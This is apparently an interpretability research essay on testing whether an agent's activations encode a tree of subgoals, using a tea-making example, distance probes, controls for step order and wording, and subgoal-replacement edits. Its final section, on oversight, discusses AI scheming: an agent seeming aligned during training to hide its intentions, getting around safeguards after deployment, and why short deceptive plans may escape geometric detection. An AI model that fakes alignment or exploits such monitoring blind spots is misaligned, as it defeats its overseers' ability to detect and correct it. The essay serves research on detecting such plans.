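Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by building the tasks themselves. In a simulated kitchen, they could decide which actions serve which subgoals and let the agent learn this from experience, so that the tree never appears in its instructions. Each subgoal should serve only one goal, since a structure with shared subgoals is not a tree. They should also check that the agent's behaviour follows the tree. For instance, if the water is already hot, the agent should skip both kettle actions but still fetch the cup.

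A single small tree would prove little. If every goal splits in two, four actions can be arranged at the bottom of the tree in only 3 ways that give different tree distances, so a blind guess would be right a third of the time. Eight actions have 315 such arrangements, and sixteen have about 640 million.

It is less obvious where to find a vector for a subgoal such as "boil water", which the agent never performs as a single action. One tempting method is to average the activations over all the actions that serve it. But averaging can produce a tree from nothing. Suppose the four tea actions have vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another, so that every pair is equally far apart. If each subgoal is the average of its two actions and "make tea" is the average of all four, the squared distances are:

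| Pair | Squared distance |
|---|---|
| make tea, boil water | 0.25 |
| boil water, fill kettle | 0.5 |
| make tea, fill kettle | 0.75 |
| boil water, prepare cup | 1 |
| boil water, fetch cup | 1.5 |
| fill kettle, switch it on | 2 |
| fill kettle, fetch cup | 2 |

The minimum spanning tree joins the pairs like those in the first two rows. It recovers all six edges, for a UUAS of 100 percent. But the actions' vectors don't indicate which actions belong together, so any other grouping would score just as well.

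Another method is to show the network one subgoal at a time, as Zhong and colleagues did with the statements in their proofs. But this measures how the network reads a subgoal, which may differ from how it plans one.

The safest method uses only the actions, taking one activation from just before each, always at the same position and layer. Suppose each activation is the sum of perpendicular vectors of length 1 for the goal, the current subgoal and the action. The squared distance would then be 2 between two actions under the same subgoal and 4 between two under different subgoals, matching the path lengths in the tree. Neighbour joining could infer the subgoals from these distances without any averaging by the researchers.

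Researchers would then fit a distance probe on some tasks and test it on others. The test tasks should include tree shapes that are missing from the training tasks, as well as new labels on familiar shapes. Dawes and colleagues did part of this by training on trees of depth 1 and 2 and testing on depths 3 and 4. Distances transferred well, but the correlation for depth was only about 0.2 to 0.3. Their probe matched plain distances to the tree, so a new test should also try squared distances. Dawes and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates scores, so researchers should choose the layer using the training tasks alone.

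### How the order of steps can imitate a tree

Even a probe that works on new trees might be detecting time. Suppose an agent goes through the tea tree depth first, finishing each branch before it starts the next. It considers "make tea", then "boil water", then the two kettle actions, and then "prepare cup" and its two actions. Someone who knows nothing about the tree could simply link each step to the next:

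| Consecutive steps | Tree distance | Correct edge? |
|---|---|---|
| make tea, boil water | 1 | yes |
| boil water, fill kettle | 1 | yes |
| fill kettle, switch it on | 2 | no |
| switch it on, prepare cup | 3 | no |
| prepare cup, fetch cup | 1 | yes |
| fetch cup, add leaves | 2 | no |

This chain recovers 3 of the 6 edges, for a UUAS of 50 percent. A random tree would get 29 percent on average. The chain does well because every goal comes immediately before its first subgoal or action. If every goal has two children, the chain recovers exactly half of the edges, regardless of the tree's size.

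Time is less likely to be mistaken for tree structure when a test uses the full set of distances. Across all 21 pairs of nodes, the correlation between tree distance and the number of steps separating two nodes is only 0.27. For the four actions alone it is 0.63, so a probe that reads only actions needs an especially careful control for time.

Brain researchers have encountered a similar problem. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, show that a common way of comparing patterns of brain activity can introduce similarities that come from the task's design. *BrainIAK*, which describes a brain-imaging software package, explains that this can happen when events occur close together in time, because background activity tends to be similar from one moment to the next.

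Consecutive activations in a neural network may be similar because attention copies recent information forward, or because the network is already preparing the next action. *Everyday robotic action* gives a human example of such preparation, in which people round their lips for the "u" in "tulip" before saying the "t".

Changing the order of the actions helps distinguish a probe that measures the tree from one that measures time. An agent can also make tea by filling the kettle, fetching the cup, switching the kettle on and then adding the leaves. The tree is the same, but the correlation between the number of steps separating two actions and their distance in the tree falls from 0.63 to −0.32. A probe that measures the tree should work in both orders. Researchers should also compare pairs of actions that are the same number of steps apart, to see whether pairs under the same subgoal are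 still closer together in the network's representations.

Before moving on to larger agents, researchers could easily try out their controls on existing small networks that make tea and coffee and have no built-in hierarchy. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* describes 12 versions of Botvinick and Plaut's network, each trained from different random weights. The networks learned two 20-step sequences for making tea and four 37-step sequences for making coffee.

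### The same actions under different trees

The test should control for wording separately, because actions under the same subgoal often share words such as "kettle". Researchers could give the actions arbitrary names and reassign the names in each task. They should also repeat the analysis with an untrained network and with shuffled trees, which have the same shape but the actions in random places.

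A stronger control uses two tasks with the same actions in the same order but different trees. Suppose an agent fetches a cup, fills the kettle, switches it on and adds tea leaves. In one kitchen, it will drink from the cup, so fetching it belongs to "prepare cup". In another, the kettle doesn't fit under the tap, and the agent needs the cup to carry water to it. Fetching the cup then belongs to "boil water", and the leaves go into a teapot that is already on the table. The tree distances from "fetch cup" are:

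| Other action | Steps away | Cup for drinking | Cup for carrying water |
|---|---|---|---|
| fill kettle | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| switch it on | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| add leaves | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The action names and the number of steps between them are the same, so neither can explain why "fetch cup" would move from one group to the other. The kitchens look different, but if the difference adds the same vector to every activation, the distances between activations don't change. If a probe trained on other tasks predicts this reversal, that would be much better evidence than a high average score.

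### Replacing one subgoal

Even this wouldn't show that the network uses the tree. In *Where's the Plan?*, for example, probes could decode a poem's coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Gemma, Qwen and Llama models tested. The researchers then patched in line-break activations from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63 percent of attempts, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two kept relying on the activation at the rhyme word itself.

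The decisive intervention for a subgoal tree would replace one subgoal, which should change its descendants but leave the sibling branches and the overall goal the same. Suppose the researchers also train the agent to make iced tea by filling the kettle and putting it in the fridge. Before the agent starts on an ordinary cup of tea, they subtract its vector for "boil water" and add the one for "chill water". The agent should still fill the kettle, but then put it in the fridge instead of switching it on. It should also fetch the cup and add the leaves as before.

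The first action should stay the same because an agent may just react to what it sees. If the edit made it pick up a jug instead of the kettle, seeing the jug might prompt everything that followed. Here the agent sees a full kettle in either case, so only the edit can explain why it opens the fridge. A second edit should test the opposite pattern by replacing "prepare cup" and leaving the kettle actions unchanged. Random vectors of the same size should have neither effect.

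The edit has to be narrow. Patching every layer at once would replace nearly everything the network had computed at that position, so we could learn little about any one subgoal from a change in behaviour. In the nearest precedent, Kobayashi and colleagues made a network pursue subgoals in new orders by switching between learned controllers. But their subgoals formed a list, so they couldn't test whether an edit spreads down one branch without affecting another.

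Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the effect of such edits. Dawes and colleagues removed the directions their probes had found while a model answered 82 questions about the nearest common ancestor of two nodes. Of the model's correct answers, 52 percent stayed correct, compared with 73 percent when they removed random directions. But removing the probes' directions also corrected 33 percent of its wrong answers, so accuracy stayed at 40 percent.

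Zhong and colleagues tried a more constructive edit on puzzles that Qwen3-4B had answered wrongly. They shifted the model's activations slightly so that their probes' output moved closer to the correct proof graph. Over 363 new attempts, the model got 47 right without the edit and between 63 and 73 with it, depending on how often they repeated it. This suggests that the probes' directions matter. But they calculated the edit from the correct graph, which may have given the model part of the solution. They also adjusted the whole graph at once, and changing one branch would allow a more precise prediction.

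The possible results would support quite different conclusions:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The probe fits its training tasks but fails on new tree shapes | No evidence of a tree |
| It works on new shapes, but so does step order, wording or an untrained network | The pattern may come from the inputs or the timing |
| Subgoals are decodable, but distances don't match the tree | The network encodes the subgoals in some other form |
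| Distances match and reverse in the paired tasks, but edits have no effect | The geometry mirrors the tree, with no evidence of use |
| An edit changes the next action only | The network uses its current step, but perhaps no subgoal |
| An edit changes one branch only, but distances don't match | The network uses subgoals without tree-shaped distances |
| Distances match, and an edit changes one branch only | The network uses a representation organised like the tree |

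A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the network may keep a second copy of the plan. A negative result for distances would not rule out that attention links the subgoals, as it links squares in the chess network.

### What the shape would be worth for oversight

Even the best result would show how a plan is organised, but not its purpose. A plan to make tea and a plan to poison someone's tea could have identical trees. Researchers would still need labelled examples, interventions or a close look at the agent's next actions to work out what a tree's nodes mean. Most trees would probably belong to harmless plans, so finding one wouldn't be a reason for alarm.

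Some harmful plans may also be too short to have a recognisable shape. In the AXRP podcast interview *Adrià Garriga-Alonso on Detecting AI Scheming*, Garriga-Alonso says he had expected that an AI system would need to compare possible futures carefully to hide its intentions from developers, but came to think that a short chain of reasoning might be enough. An agent wants something, realises that it won't get it unless it seems aligned, and therefore does whatever seems aligned at that moment.

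A three-step chain is too short to detect from geometry. The distances between any three points fit a tree exactly if they satisfy the triangle inequality, so three steps of a plan would look no more tree-like than three unrelated activations. The four-point test needs at least four points, and a reliable result needs many more.

His interviewer, Daniel Filan, replied that carrying out a harmful plan after deployment might take much more planning, because the agent would have to get around people and safeguards. Garriga-Alonso agreed this could be true if the safeguards were complicated enough. A search for trees may therefore be better at finding elaborate plans than the simple decision to behave well during training.

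Garriga-Alonso originally hoped to detect an agent choosing between imagined futures, rather than a tree. An agent that plans this way must score each future and pick the one with the highest score, and a researcher might recognise that step without understanding how the network represents the futures. Filan objected that an agent could also score actions for a trivial, immediate goal, such as waving an arm. The method would therefore find choices between alternatives, as in a search tree, without showing how far ahead the agent is planning.

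A subgoal tree could be most useful for checking an agent's written plan. If an agent writes that it will boil water and prepare a cup, but its activations form three well-separated branches, an auditor would know that the plan omits something and which moments to examine. The extra branch might be a harmless subgoal, such as keeping the worktop dry. To find out, the auditor could watch what the agent does when that branch is active, or remove the branch and see which actions disappear.
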